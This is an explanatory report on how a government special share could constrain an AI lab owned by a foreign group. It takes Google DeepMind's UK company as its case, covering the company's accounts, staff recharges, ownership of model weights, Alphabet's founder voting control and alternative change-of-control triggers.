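# Special shares in an AI lab owned by a foreign parent: changes of control above the subsidiary and transfers inside the group

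## Special shares and control that sits higher in the group

A special share, also called a golden share, gives its holder, usually a government, vetoes or powers of appointment instead of a claim on profit. Britain took several when it privatised state companies in the 1980s. It still has one in BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, and one in Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and nuclear propulsion units for submarines. Such a share lets a state give up ownership of a company but keep a say over a few decisions, such as the sale of a sensitive business.

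A government could also take a special share in an AI lab, but some labs belong to foreign groups. Google DeepMind is based in London, and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its group) is Alphabet Inc., a US company. The UK government has no known special share in Google DeepMind, so the case is hypothetical. It is still useful because the British precedents people usually cite involve companies with no foreign parent.

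### Whom the articles bind

The rights of a special share are written into the company's articles of association, its internal rulebook. Under *Part 3 A company's constitution* of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), every UK company must have articles, which form its constitution together with certain resolutions and agreements. Section 33 makes the constitution binding on the company and its members, the shareholders named in its register. The official notes to section 33 call the result a special kind of contract. It gives rights only to the company and its members, because Parliament excluded company constitutions from the rule that sometimes lets outsiders enforce contracts made for their benefit.

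This is why a government that wants a veto takes a share, even a share of £1, because a minister without one is not a party to the contract. The same rule limits the minister's reach further up the group. A company that owns the lab's owner is not a member of the lab, so the lab's articles put no duty on it. (Directors are bound by section 171 of the Act, which requires them to act in accordance with their company's constitution.) To bind the company at the top, a government needs a separate promise from it.

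Shareholders can change most articles by special resolution, which takes three-quarters of the votes. In a wholly owned subsidiary the parent has all of the ordinary votes, so it could remove a veto written into the articles as a plain rule whenever it chose. A veto attached to a special share is protected by the law on class rights, the rights that belong to one class of shares. Section 630, in *Part 17 A company's share capital*, lets a company vary those rights only as its articles provide or, if they have no such provision, with the consent of the holders of that class, which for a special share means its single holder.

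The official notes to section 630 of the *Companies Act 2006* explain that class rights typically concern votes, dividends and the return of capital when a company closes. A rule that most directors must be British does not look much like any of these, so drafters expressly tie such rules to the special share in the articles. In the articles of BAE Systems (2025), article 11 lists the rules that matter to the government and treats any change to them as a variation of the special share's rights, which needs the holder's written consent. The articles of Rolls-Royce Holdings (2022) do the same, and also cover any proposal to wind the company up voluntarily.

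Definitions are less well protected at Rolls-Royce Holdings. The company must tell the minister about any proposed change to article 2, which defines terms such as "Group". The minister then has 20 business days to object that the change harms the special share's rights, and the company may go ahead if there is no objection. Because a definition can determine how far a veto reaches, the department needs to check these notices before the deadline.

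The special share has little monetary value. Rolls-Royce Holdings' *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026) lists one special share and 8,443,808,552 ordinary shares at the end of 2025. The special share's holder may attend and speak at general meetings but cannot vote. If the company closes, the holder gets back the share's £1 before anyone else is paid, and nothing more.

### A chain of four companies

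Suppose that a government holds a special share in company D, an AI lab at the bottom of this chain:

```
A   ultimate parent; its shares trade on a stock exchange
|
B   holding company
|
C   immediate parent; holds all the ordinary shares in D
|
D   the lab; the government holds one special share
```

D's register of members lists only C and the minister. If a buyer acquires every share in A, A's register changes but D's does not, because A still owns B, B still owns C and C still owns D. The buyer can nevertheless replace A's board and, working down the chain, the boards of B, C and D.

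Ordinary drafting does little to address control that sits higher in the group. Both BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce Holdings define the holder of a share as the member whose name is in the register. Neither company recognises a trust or any other interest behind that name, except where the law or its rules on foreign shareholders require it.

Next suppose that nobody buys any shares. C also owns E, a sister company of the lab, D. D's researchers start working on E's projects, and D copies the files containing its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) to E. After a year or two D may be a lab mostly in name, but no share register in the group has changed because no shares have moved.

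Accounts can show some movement like this, though late and only in part. Devonport Royal Dockyard (2026), a British naval dockyard company wholly owned by Babcock International Group, employed an average of 9,502 people in the year to March 2025. It billed other Babcock companies for the cost of 120 of them, up from 24 the year before, and the amount billed rose from about £1.7 million to £7.7 million. Nothing about this is odd, and 120 people are little more than 1% of the workforce. But the dockyard's share capital did not change, so a government would have to read the accounts to see the increase. Even the accounts give an incomplete picture, because the dockyard uses an exemption that spares a wholly owned subsidiary from the usual disclosure of transactions with its parent and the parent's other wholly owned companies.

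### Three senses of control

"Control" can mean legal ownership, voting control or practical control, and different people can hold each. The legal owner is whoever is named in the share register, which for D's ordinary shares is C. Voting control belongs to whoever can carry resolutions and choose the directors. C casts the votes in D, but B chooses C's directors and A chooses B's, so in substance whoever commands a majority in A has voting control of D. Practical control belongs to the people whose instructions D's directors and staff actually follow. In a group that runs research as one worldwide team, that could be a manager who works for E and owns no shares.

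At Devonport Royal Dockyard, for example, other Babcock companies paid five of the twelve directors who held office between the start of the financial year and the signing of the accounts. This doesn't prove that those directors took orders from elsewhere, but it does mean that the membership of a subsidiary's board is weak evidence of where its decisions come from.

Drafters can write different senses of control into a clause, and small differences in wording can change which companies it covers. BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce both limit foreign shareholders, and both treat some British companies as foreign because of who controls them. At BAE Systems, a British company is under foreign control if a third or more of its directors are foreigners or are accustomed to following foreigners' instructions, or if foreigners hold shares with more than 30% of its votes. The articles of Rolls-Royce Holdings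 contain almost the same two tests but join them with "and" instead of "or", so a company must meet both. A British company whose directors habitually do what a foreign backer with 20% of the votes suggests would therefore count as foreign-controlled at BAE but not at Rolls-Royce.

### What the two British shares protect

A single foreign person may hold up to 15% of the votes in BAE Systems, but must stay below 15% in Rolls-Royce Holdings. Both limits cover any shares in which the person has an interest, so a foreign investor cannot avoid the limit by using a British nominee. When BAE's directors believe that someone is over the limit, they must give notice requiring the excess to be sold within 21 days. The shares named in the notice lose their votes at once, and the company sells them if the owner does not. Rolls-Royce has a similar procedure, except that the votes pass to the chairman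 of the meeting until the matter is settled.

The directors, not the minister, identify the foreign holder, serve the notice and force the sale, and both sets of articles make the directors' decisions final. The special share stops the other shareholders from repealing the rule, which is a narrower power than stopping a purchase.

The minister can also agree to loosen the rule. In an earlier announcement, BAE Systems reported that the Trade and Industry Secretary, who then held the share, had consented to removing a 49.5% ceiling on combined foreign holdings. She also gave up the provisions for a government-appointed director, and accepted a British majority on the board in place of a rule that every executive director be British. The strength of a special share therefore depends partly on how much the government of the day wants to preserve it.

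The rules on directors' nationality are still in force. At BAE Systems, a majority of the board must be British, as must the chief executive and any executive chair. The rules at Rolls-Royce Holdings are looser. Either its chief executive or its chairman may be a US or EU citizen if the other is British, and up to half of the directors may be foreign. If the chief executive is not British, the board must set up a security committee of British directors with the necessary clearances, and the most senior person in the nuclear business must be British.

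The Rolls-Royce case is the only one with a disposal clause, which requires consent before a company sells or gives away important assets. BAE Systems has none among the articles that its special share protects. Under article 18 of Rolls-Royce Holdings, the board needs the minister's written consent before it disposes of the whole or a material part of either the submarine propulsion business or the group's assets taken together. It must also use its powers to prevent its subsidiaries from doing so without consent. "Material" means at least 25%, measured by net assets, by sale price against net assets, or by average profits over three years.

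That clause contains an exemption that is harmless at Rolls-Royce but could do a great deal of harm in a subsidiary. The board may transfer any asset to any other member of the "Group" without consent. Rolls-Royce Holdings defines the Group as itself, its subsidiaries and other firms that they control through ownership. All the other members sit below the special share, so a reactor business that moves from one Rolls-Royce company to another remains under a company in which the minister has a veto. If D's articles copied the clause and kept this definition, a large transfer from D to its sister E would fall outside the exemption and need consent. If the drafter instead used the everyday sense of "Group", meaning every company under A, D could transfer everything it has to E without consent.

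### Why the precedents do not settle the matter

BAE Systems plc and Rolls-Royce Holdings plc are each the listed company at the top of their group. The operating company, Rolls-Royce plc, is a member of the Rolls-Royce Holdings group, according to the notice of Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The government's share is in Holdings. Because no company sits above Holdings, a buyer can take over the group only by acquiring Holdings' own shares, to which the foreign limit applies. Assets transferred within the group remain under Holdings, where the special share is held. The difficulty with D therefore does not arise for either company.

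Some special shares are in subsidiaries. The Defence Secretary holds one in Devonport Royal Dockyard, which belongs to Babcock. It lets the minister overrule the ordinary shareholders' votes in certain extreme circumstances set out in the dockyard's articles. If someone bought Babcock, the dockyard's ordinary shares would not change hands, and whether the minister could act would depend on how the articles describe those circumstances. Lawyers use the word "trigger" for the event, as defined in a clause or statute, that allows the holder to use its rights.

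A lab in Google DeepMind's position has the same structure as the dockyard, but with a foreign company at the top. The best-known British trigger, a 15% limit on foreign holdings, makes no sense there because a foreign group already owns the lab outright. Other triggers would have to cover two events. One is an upstream change of control, in which someone new comes to control Alphabet or a company between Alphabet and the lab, while the lab's own shares do not change hands. The other is an intra-group transfer, in which the lab's staff, computing capacity or weights move to another company with the same ultimate parent.

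## What Google DeepMind's UK company owns and employs

A special share has to be a share in one registered company, but Google DeepMind is an organisation inside Google, with staff in London, California and elsewhere. The British company that has the DeepMind name is DeepMind Technologies Limited ("the UK company"). A minister who wanted a special share in the lab would most likely take it in the UK company, so the share's strength would depend on what that company has and does.

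DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, which the UK company's directors approved in July 2025, is the best source on what the company owns and employs. The 2025 accounts were due on 30 September 2026, according to the *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* page on the company-data site CompTrack, so anyone drafting the terms of an actual special share should look for newer accounts.

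### The organisation and the company

The organisation took its present form in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. In the 2024 accounts, the UK company's directors describe the merger as an internal alignment of priorities that had no impact on the company's operations. That may well be accurate, because the merger changed who worked with whom and on what, while the UK company went on selling research to other Alphabet companies. Its turnover rose from £1,081 million in 2022 (DeepMind, 2023) to £1,527 million in 2023, then fell to £1,325 million in 2024, but the directors do not link either change to the merger.

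Google reorganised the lab again in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, had given up the title of chief executive and become chairman. Nobody took over the title. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the lab from Mountain View, California, and reports to Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

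Google could do all this without changing the UK company's board. When the 2024 accounts were signed off, the company had two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu was a director. Companies House, the official register of British companies, lists Yi as an attorney with an address at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and Bohan as a business executive with an address in Dublin.

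A government that used a special share to appoint a third director would therefore put its appointee on a board that doesn't include the people who lead the research. The appointee might also learn little there. In the statement on their duties in the company's accounts, the directors explain that management sends information on research collaborations and compliance to Alphabet's board and also to them. They leave day-to-day operational decisions to management. Alphabet publishes a version of this statement separately, as DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*.

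### Who employs the researchers

Other Alphabet companies employ the UK company's workforce. The directors stated this in the accounts for 2022 and again in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which cover 2023.

A researcher in London has an employment contract with another Alphabet company, which pays the salary and bills the UK company for it. Bills between group companies for staff or services are called recharges. The UK company includes the cost in the fees it charges for research. In 2024 its staff and related costs were £1,011.9 million, about nine-tenths of its administrative expenses, up from £826.2 million in 2023. The auditor, Ernst & Young, considered the risk that management might override the controls on these recharges, and tested how the company had calculated them.

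Devonport Royal Dockyard employs its own workforce, so a special share in the dockyard at least attaches to the employer.

The accounts do not name the companies that employ the lab's staff. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "Google UK" had received a letter from two unions seeking recognition for the lab's British employees. Recognition would cover about 1,000 staff. British unions address such requests to the employer, so Google UK probably employs many of the London researchers. The evidence is weak, however, because the unions may have written to the best-known company.

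Drafters would need to be careful with the word "employee". In the emissions section of the same accounts, the directors count commuting and business travel by "the Company's employees", although elsewhere they state that other companies employ the workforce. If the articles gave the minister a veto over moving the UK company's employees to another business, Google could argue that the veto doesn't apply because the company has no employees.

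The directors treat dependence on other group companies' staff as one of the principal risks to the business, warning that the UK company could suffer if those companies fail to attract and retain talent. For example, Nolan reported that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026.

### What is on the balance sheet

At the end of 2024 the UK company had total assets of £687.4 million. Hardly any of this was equipment or technology:

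| Asset | £ million |
|---|---|
| Money due from other Alphabet companies | 459.1 |
| VAT due back | 121.5 |
| Corporation tax due back | 90.0 |
| Deferred tax, mostly past losses that can reduce future tax | 14.2 |
| Goodwill | 1.2 |
| Prepayments | 1.1 |
| Furniture and fixtures | 0.2 |

(The items differ slightly from the total because of rounding.)

Two-thirds of the UK company's assets are debts that sister companies owe it, and nearly all the rest are tax claims. The debts include cash, because the company takes part in a cash pool, in which group companies pass their spare cash to one member of the group. The UK company relies on a written assurance from Google LLC, a US company between it and Alphabet, that Google LLC will support it financially for at least 12 months.

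The company's information technology equipment cost £709,000 and now has a book value of zero. Its remaining tangible assets are £176,000 of furniture and fixtures, and it bought only £6,000 more in 2024. These figures would be strange for a frontier AI company unless someone else owns the computers it uses.

The energy figures support that reading. The directors report that the company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024 across all the operations it controls. That averages about 840 kilowatts, which is plausible for a set of London offices, but large AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. Other companies must therefore control the computers that train Google's models.

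The UK company may once have paid for more of that computing than it does now. In the accounts for 2019, the directors blamed rising costs partly on technical infrastructure, according to City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. Administrative expenses other than staff and related costs fell from about £564 million in 2023 to about £102 million in 2024. The directors attribute the overall fall in expenses to lower recharges from group companies but do not specify which recharges fell. The group may have stopped billing the UK company for computing. If so, most of the lab's computing left the company's accounts within a year without the company having to sell any machines.

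The balance sheet does not show who owns the lab's models. The UK company records all its research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, not as an asset, so a model's weights would have no book value even if the company owned them outright. The only intangible asset in the accounts is £1.157 million of goodwill, which is what a buyer pays for a business above the value of its separate assets. A disposal clause that measured assets by their book value would therefore not cover the weights.

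The company has issued only one share, so a government's special share would be its second. The existing share is an ordinary share with a nominal value of £0.0001 and one vote, and it belongs to DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company. The company paid a dividend of £175 million on it in 2023.

### How a contract research company works

All of the UK company's £1,325 million turnover in 2024 was payment from other Alphabet companies for research and development. That makes it a contract research company, one that other companies in the group pay to do research for them. Multinational groups often use such companies, and the usual arrangement runs like this:

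1. A group company signs a service agreement that describes the research and sets the method for calculating the fee.
2. The contract research company does the work, using its own staff and equipment or those of other group companies.
3. It adds up its costs, adds a margin and bills the customer.
4. The customer takes the results and any profit from using them.

The accounts confirm the first three steps. The UK company has service agreements with other group companies and includes a margin in its fees. The exact formula is not public, but turnover exceeded administrative expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The directors use the same kind of disclosure exemption as the Devonport dockyard, so the accounts leave out which Alphabet companies buy the research and what each pays.

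The fourth step concerns who owns the results. The customer in such an arrangement normally does, because it pays for the research whether or not anything useful comes of it. The research company gives up the chance of a large profit in return for a fairly safe one. Tax authorities look closely at these arrangements because a group could otherwise do expensive research in one country and book the profits from it in another.

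Groups need to write this into their contracts because the default under British law is different. Under the Patents Act 1977 and the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, inventions and written works that employees produce as part of their jobs generally belong to the employer. A customer that merely commissions a work does not automatically own the copyright in it, so the owner has to assign it to the customer.

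A contract research company usually employs its researchers, so the legal default favours the company. Here, other Alphabet companies employ the researchers, so the default would give the results to those employers, and the usual contract would give them to the customers. The UK company would own the results only if an agreement said so. There may be such an agreement, because groups sometimes assign staff inventions to the company that directs the work before passing them on to the customer, but the accounts do not describe one.

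The UK company's accounts record revenue as "control of the promised service is transferred" to the customer. This accounting phrase describes when a supplier has earned its fee. It doesn't establish whether the customer owns everything under the contract or the UK company kept some of the rights and licensed them.

### Who owns Gemini's weights

Ownership of the weights of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, can only be inferred, because the 2024 accounts do not mention Gemini and the service agreements are not public.

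Another Alphabet company, perhaps Google LLC, most likely owns the Gemini weights. The strongest evidence is the UK company's income. Google sells access to Gemini and builds it into its products, so a company that owned the weights would normally charge the sellers for a licence, but the UK company reports income only from research fees. It also has no computers large enough to train or run such models, and its parent company's group paid for the staff and the machines.

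This could be wrong. The UK company might own some rights and let the rest of the group use them for free, or the research fee might include a licence payment under another name. Different models could also have different owners, particularly the older ones and the scientific systems developed in London before the merger with Google Brain.

Legal ownership of a model's weights is uncertain because it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers produced by a training process. A company keeps control of its weights mainly by keeping them secret, which depends on who runs the servers and who has permission to copy the files. At Google DeepMind, companies other than the UK one probably control both the servers and that permission. So even if a contract gave the UK company title to Gemini, the files would probably still be on another company's machines.

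A disposal clause covers only the company's own assets. If the UK company never owned the weights, Google LLC could copy them to any other company, and the minister would have no disposal by the UK company to veto.

### The intellectual property that left in 2019

The UK company owned some intellectual property at one time. Its 2019 accounts, quoted by City A.M., record that on 31 October 2019 it "distributed intellectual property assets which had a nil book value" to another group company. A distribution is a transfer of value from a company to its owners, usually as a cash dividend but sometimes as property. The nil book value doesn't show what the assets were worth, because a company that never records its research as an asset will report a nil book value however valuable the research is.

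City A.M. connected the distribution with Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business in 2019. DeepMind handed over its research on predicting illness from patient records and its contracts with the National Health Service (NHS), including those for Streams, an app that helped hospital staff manage clinical tasks. The health work was already controversial. DeepMind had access to 1.6 million patient records, and in 2017 the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health data, found that the NHS had shared them without an appropriate legal basis.

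The sentence in the accounts does not name Streams or the company that received the assets. The newspaper made the connection to Streams. It is an obvious candidate for the intellectual property because the team that built it was moving to Google, which would have needed the software.

There are some reasons to suspect that more was involved. The distribution came in the middle of a reorganisation, which can be pieced together from filings at Companies House:

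- On 30 August 2019, officers took up their posts at two new companies, DeepMind Holdings Limited and DeepMind Labs Limited.
- On 24 October, the UK company issued new shares.
- On 28 October, its directors made a solvency statement, a declaration that the company could pay its debts, and the company filed a new statement of its capital.
- On 31 October, it distributed the intellectual property.
- On 4 November, DeepMind Holdings replaced Alphabet at Companies House as the UK company's registered controller.

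The 28 October paperwork looks like a reduction of share capital. British private companies can use a solvency statement to cancel share capital and turn it into distributable reserves. A company with large past losses might need to do this before it could lawfully distribute anything, so the step would have been just as necessary whether the company was distributing one hospital app or everything the lab had invented.

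In 2019 the company spent £717 million and earned £265.5 million, little more than a third of its costs. The group covered the difference. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* reports that Google's Irish unit waived a £1.1 billion loan to the company that year. The 2024 balance sheet still contains a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million, presumably the same money.

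A company that bears the cost of its own research has a good claim to the results, but that claim is much weaker if its customers pay all its costs plus a margin. The UK company bore its own research costs in 2019, and by 2023 its customers were paying all its costs plus a margin. If Alphabet was planning that change in the autumn of 2019, it would have made sense to move the existing inventions to the company that was going to own the future ones. That motive is a guess, and the tax and accounting reasons for such a move could have applied to the health business alone. It remains unclear whether the distribution covered only Streams or more of DeepMind's technology.

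The company transferred intellectual property to another member of its group. The public account of the transfer was one sentence, published more than a year later, which gave the value as nil. A minister holding a special share would have needed a right to request a list of the assets to find out what had been transferred.

### The failed attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders had worried from the start that Google could take control of the company's intellectual property. In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two sides signed a contract meant to stop Google from doing so unilaterally. 9to5Google reported this, citing The Economist's magazine *1843*, which relied on a person familiar with the deal. The 2024 accounts do not mention any such contract, and it is unclear whether it affected the 2019 distribution.

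The founders later spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Their proposals included giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit. Google turned them down, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

DeepMind Labs, one of the two companies set up in August 2019, may have been part of this effort. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED* page lists it as a company limited by guarantee, a form that many British charities and nonprofits use. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a fixed sum, often £1, if it closes with debts. Two of its directors resigned on 12 July 2021, less than three months after the talks ended, and the company has since been dissolved. The timing would fit a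 company that was created to help DeepMind become independent and was no longer needed, but its listed business was research and development, and Alphabet could have had some other use for it.

If the founders had succeeded, a special share might have been the wrong instrument, because a company limited by guarantee has no shares to issue. A government would instead have had to become a member and have its vetoes written into the articles as membership rights. The government might also have had much more to protect, if the new body had owned its research and employed its own staff.

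## How control of Alphabet could change and which clauses would notice

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, can together outvote all of Alphabet's other shareholders. A change of control above the UK company would therefore most likely begin with something that happens to their shares or a reorganisation they approve.

### The founders' votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. A class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has none. All three receive the same dividends. Classes A and C trade on Nasdaq, while the founders own most of class B.

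Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the holdings on 6 April 2026:

| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | 0 | 389,051,160 | 27.4% |
| Sergey Brin | 37,469 | 358,939,978 | 25.3% |
| Everyone else | 5,823,627,644 | 87,787,903 | 47.3% |

A holder's share of the votes is the votes they hold divided by all the votes:

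```
share of votes = (a + 10b) / (A + 10B)

a, b = the holder's class A and class B shares
A, B = all class A and class B shares
```

The founders together have about 7,479.9 million votes out of 14,181.5 million, or 52.7%.

Neither founder alone has a majority of the votes, and the proxy statement generally treats each as having sole power over his own votes. Under a clause that applies only when one person controls Alphabet, neither founder would therefore count as controlling it, unless the clause treats the two men as one person. DeepMind's 2024 accounts name Alphabet itself as the "ultimate controlling party", so a clause that used that accounting term would not cover the founders at all.

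### How many shares the founders could give up

A class B share normally becomes a class A share when its owner sells it. The owner can also convert it at any time and keep the resulting class A share. When a founder sells, the founders' share of the votes falls slightly more than when a founder converts, because a founder who converts keeps the class A vote.

If the founders sell *x* million class B shares, they lose 10*x* million votes. The total falls by only 9*x* million, because each buyer gets a share with one vote. The founders drop below half when:

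```
(7,479.9 - 10x) / (14,181.5 - 9x) < 0.5,   so x > 70.8
```

If they convert the shares and keep them, their own votes and the total both fall by 9*x* million:

```
(7,479.9 - 9x) / (14,181.5 - 9x) < 0.5,   so x > 86.5
```

The same calculation with 0.25 in place of 0.5 gives the number for 25%. The percentages in the table are shares of the founders' combined class B holding.

| To fall below | Class B shares sold | Class B shares converted and kept |
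|---|---|---|
| 50% of votes | 70.8 million (9%) | 86.5 million (12%) |
| 25% of votes | 507.7 million (68%) | 582.9 million (78%) |

The founders would lose their majority of the votes by selling less than a tenth of their class B shares, but would have to sell about two-thirds to fall below a quarter.

Alphabet could also dilute the founders' voting power by issuing class A shares, but it would need to issue about 778 million to bring their share of the votes down to 50%. At the price on 2 June 2026, those shares would cost investors about $280 billion. That month Alphabet arranged to sell 39.7 million class A shares, including a block for the investment group Berkshire Hathaway, on terms set out in its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). Those sales would lower the founders' share of the votes only from 52.7% to 52.6%.

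The founders' own disposals matter more. Under agreements with Alphabet, each founder must hold at least as many class C shares as class B shares, and any excess class B shares convert to class A. This stops a founder from selling most of his financial stake while keeping his votes. Brin is close to this limit. According to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), he gave away 437,500 class A and 437,500 class C shares in February 2026, leaving him with 359.8 million class C shares held directly. He had 358.9 million class B shares in April. If he disposes of many more class C shares, he will have to give up class B votes.

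The agreements generally end once the founders together hold less than 34% of the votes. The founders would reach that point after selling about 383 million class B shares.

### Takeover, sale and death

In a merger, a buyer would acquire Alphabet and every company below it. The founders could block the shareholder vote. The buyer could not win them over by offering more per share than class A holders receive, because the founders' agreements bar them from accepting it. Alphabet's shares were worth about $4.4 trillion in June 2026, so very few buyers could attempt a merger.

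If the founders sold all their shares to one buyer, they would give up control of Alphabet, but the buyer would not gain it from those shares alone. The founders' 748 million class B shares would become class A shares when sold, which would reduce the total number of votes. The buyer would hold about 10% of the votes, having paid about $270 billion at the June 2026 price.

A founder's death has a similar effect. His class B shares become class A shares, unless he has arranged for the other founder to take over his votes. Without an arrangement, if Page died first, Brin's share of the votes would rise from 25.3% to 33.6% without his acquiring anything, and Page's heirs would have about 3.6%. If Brin died first, Page would have about 35.5%. With an arrangement, the survivor would vote both holdings, 52.7% of the total votes, for nine months, after which the dead founder's shares would convert.

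Alphabet's founders can also transfer class B shares to each other while both are alive, and the shares keep their ten votes each. One founder could therefore become Alphabet's majority shareholder through a private transfer between two existing board members.

### Loss of control with no successor

The founders could also lose control gradually through years of sales and gifts, without anyone else gaining it. If both founders' class B shares became class A, the founders or their heirs would have about 10% of the votes. BlackRock, the largest outside holder in the proxy statement's table, would have less than 5%.

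Some shareholders want to end founder control directly. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* includes a proposal that the board move to one vote per share, on a suggested seven-year timetable. On the spring 2026 figures, the founders would then have about 12% of the votes if class C shares also got a vote. The founders can vote down such a proposal as long as they have their majority.

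The founders could still choose the board after falling below 50% of all votes, because Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a candidate for director to win a majority only of the votes present at the meeting. If holders of 90% of the votes took part, 45% would be enough. The founders could sell about 185 million class B shares before falling to that level, compared with 71 million before falling to 50%.

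A government might reasonably worry less about the founders losing control than about a takeover. Alphabet would then have scattered shareholders and a powerful board, like most large American companies. But the founders could no longer block a bid, and the remaining obstacles would be weaker. Delaware law, which governs Alphabet, restricts mergers with anyone who has held 15% or more of the voting stock for less than three years, but Alphabet's board can waive this restriction by approving the deal.

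### New companies in the chain

Alphabet replaced Google Inc. as the group's ultimate parent in October 2015. Google made the change through a merger under section 251(g) of Delaware's company law, which lets a company create a holding company above itself without a shareholder vote. Google's *8-K*, a report to the US securities regulator, explains that each Google share became an Alphabet share with the same rights. Alphabet's *8-K12B*, a companion filing, adds that the conversion was automatic, so shareholders did not have to exchange anything.

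Google Ireland Holdings, an Irish company in the group, held the UK company's shares both before and after the merger. The ultimate parent changed, but the same people held the same votes in the new one.

In 2019 DeepMind Holdings became the UK company's direct owner, while Alphabet stayed at the top of the chain. A group can make this kind of change for tax or accounting reasons, or to simplify its structure, without changing who controls the company.

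A spin-off would be more serious because the lab would no longer belong to Alphabet and would have a separate board. Alphabet could put the lab under a new company and distribute that company's shares to its own shareholders. The founders might keep their voting majority if the new company copied Alphabet's share classes, but not if every share had one vote.

A court or regulator could also order Alphabet to break up. Either Alphabet or the order would then decide which part got the lab. The choice would be awkward because the lab's models serve many of the group's businesses. Alphabet reports the central development of its most advanced models separately from both Google Services and Google Cloud. If the lab stayed with Alphabet while the data centres it uses went to another owner, control of the lab would be unchanged, but it could lose the computers it needs.

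### A government as shareholder

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump confirmed discussions about the US government taking stakes in AI companies, and described an arrangement in which the public would become "a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that under one plan OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which could pay its returns to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger public stake of 50%.

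It was not clear how the government would do this. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, no legal mechanism existed, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. The IBM stake was part of a $2 billion programme that gave quantum computing companies grants in return for shares.

Reports in July gave figures for a possible US government stake in OpenAI. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) put it at 5%, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5%. It is unclear what became of the talks after that.

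Alphabet may never have been part of the discussions about US government equity stakes in AI developers. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Anthropic was staying out. But Trump had also spoken of meeting "all the big" developers, and a programme that began with the three named companies could later extend to Google.

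A 5% stake in Alphabet would give the US government only about 4% of the votes if Alphabet issued class A shares, and none if it issued class C shares. But Alphabet's board can also issue preferred shares without shareholder approval and decide what rights they carry, so it could in principle give the US government a special share in the parent company. A British minister with a special share in the UK company might then face a US veto at the parent level.

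### Four possible triggers

A drafter could define the trigger for the minister's rights in at least four ways:

- Share transfer: someone transfers ordinary shares in the UK company.
- Immediate parent: a majority of the votes in DeepMind Holdings moves to a different direct owner.
- Votes: a person, or a group of people acting together, gains more than 25% of the votes in the ultimate parent.
- Board: a person, or a group of people acting together, gains the power to appoint most of the ultimate parent's directors.

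The 25% figure is only an example, and screening laws have thresholds of their own.

In the votes and board triggers, "ultimate parent" has to mean the company that was at the top immediately before the event. If it meant the company at the top afterwards, a takeover of Alphabet by a company with thousands of small shareholders would not count, because the buyer would be the new ultimate parent and no one would have gained 25% of it.

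"Acting together" also needs a definition. Vanguard, the fund manager, used to report the Alphabet shares of its various businesses as one holding, which would have been about 8.5% of class A in April 2026. After an internal realignment in January, Vanguard said those businesses would report separately, and Alphabet now says it doesn't know whether any of them owns more than 5%. The combined holding, once the largest in class A, no longer appears in the proxy statement's table, although Vanguard's funds may not have sold any shares.

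This table applies the four triggers, exactly as worded above, to each event. It treats the founders as two separate people.

| Event | What changes | Share transfer | Immediate parent | Votes | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer acquires Alphabet in a merger | A new owner controls the whole group | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A founder dies and his shares become class A | The founders' majority ends | No | No | No | No |
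| One founder passes all his class B shares to the other | One person has a majority | No | No | No | Yes |
| The founders gradually sell, with no successor | The founders' majority ends | No | No | No | No |
| Alphabet goes above Google Inc. (2015) | Nothing of substance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind Holdings becomes the direct owner (2019) | Nothing of substance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alphabet spins off a company that is above DeepMind Holdings | The lab leaves Alphabet | No | No | No | No |
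| A regulator makes Alphabet sell DeepMind Holdings | The lab gets a new owner | No | Yes | No | No |
| The US government takes 5% of Alphabet | Little, unless it also gets special rights | No | No | No | No |

### Missed changes and false alarms

The share-transfer trigger performs worst, because the only event in the table that meets it is the harmless 2019 change. It would cover a direct sale of the UK company, but a seller could avoid it by selling DeepMind Holdings instead.

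Even the "yes" for 2019 is uncertain, because DeepMind Holdings may have become the owner through that October's share issue and apparent capital reduction. If it received new shares and the UK company cancelled the old ones, nobody transferred any shares. A clause meant to cover a change of direct owner should therefore include share issues as well as transfers.

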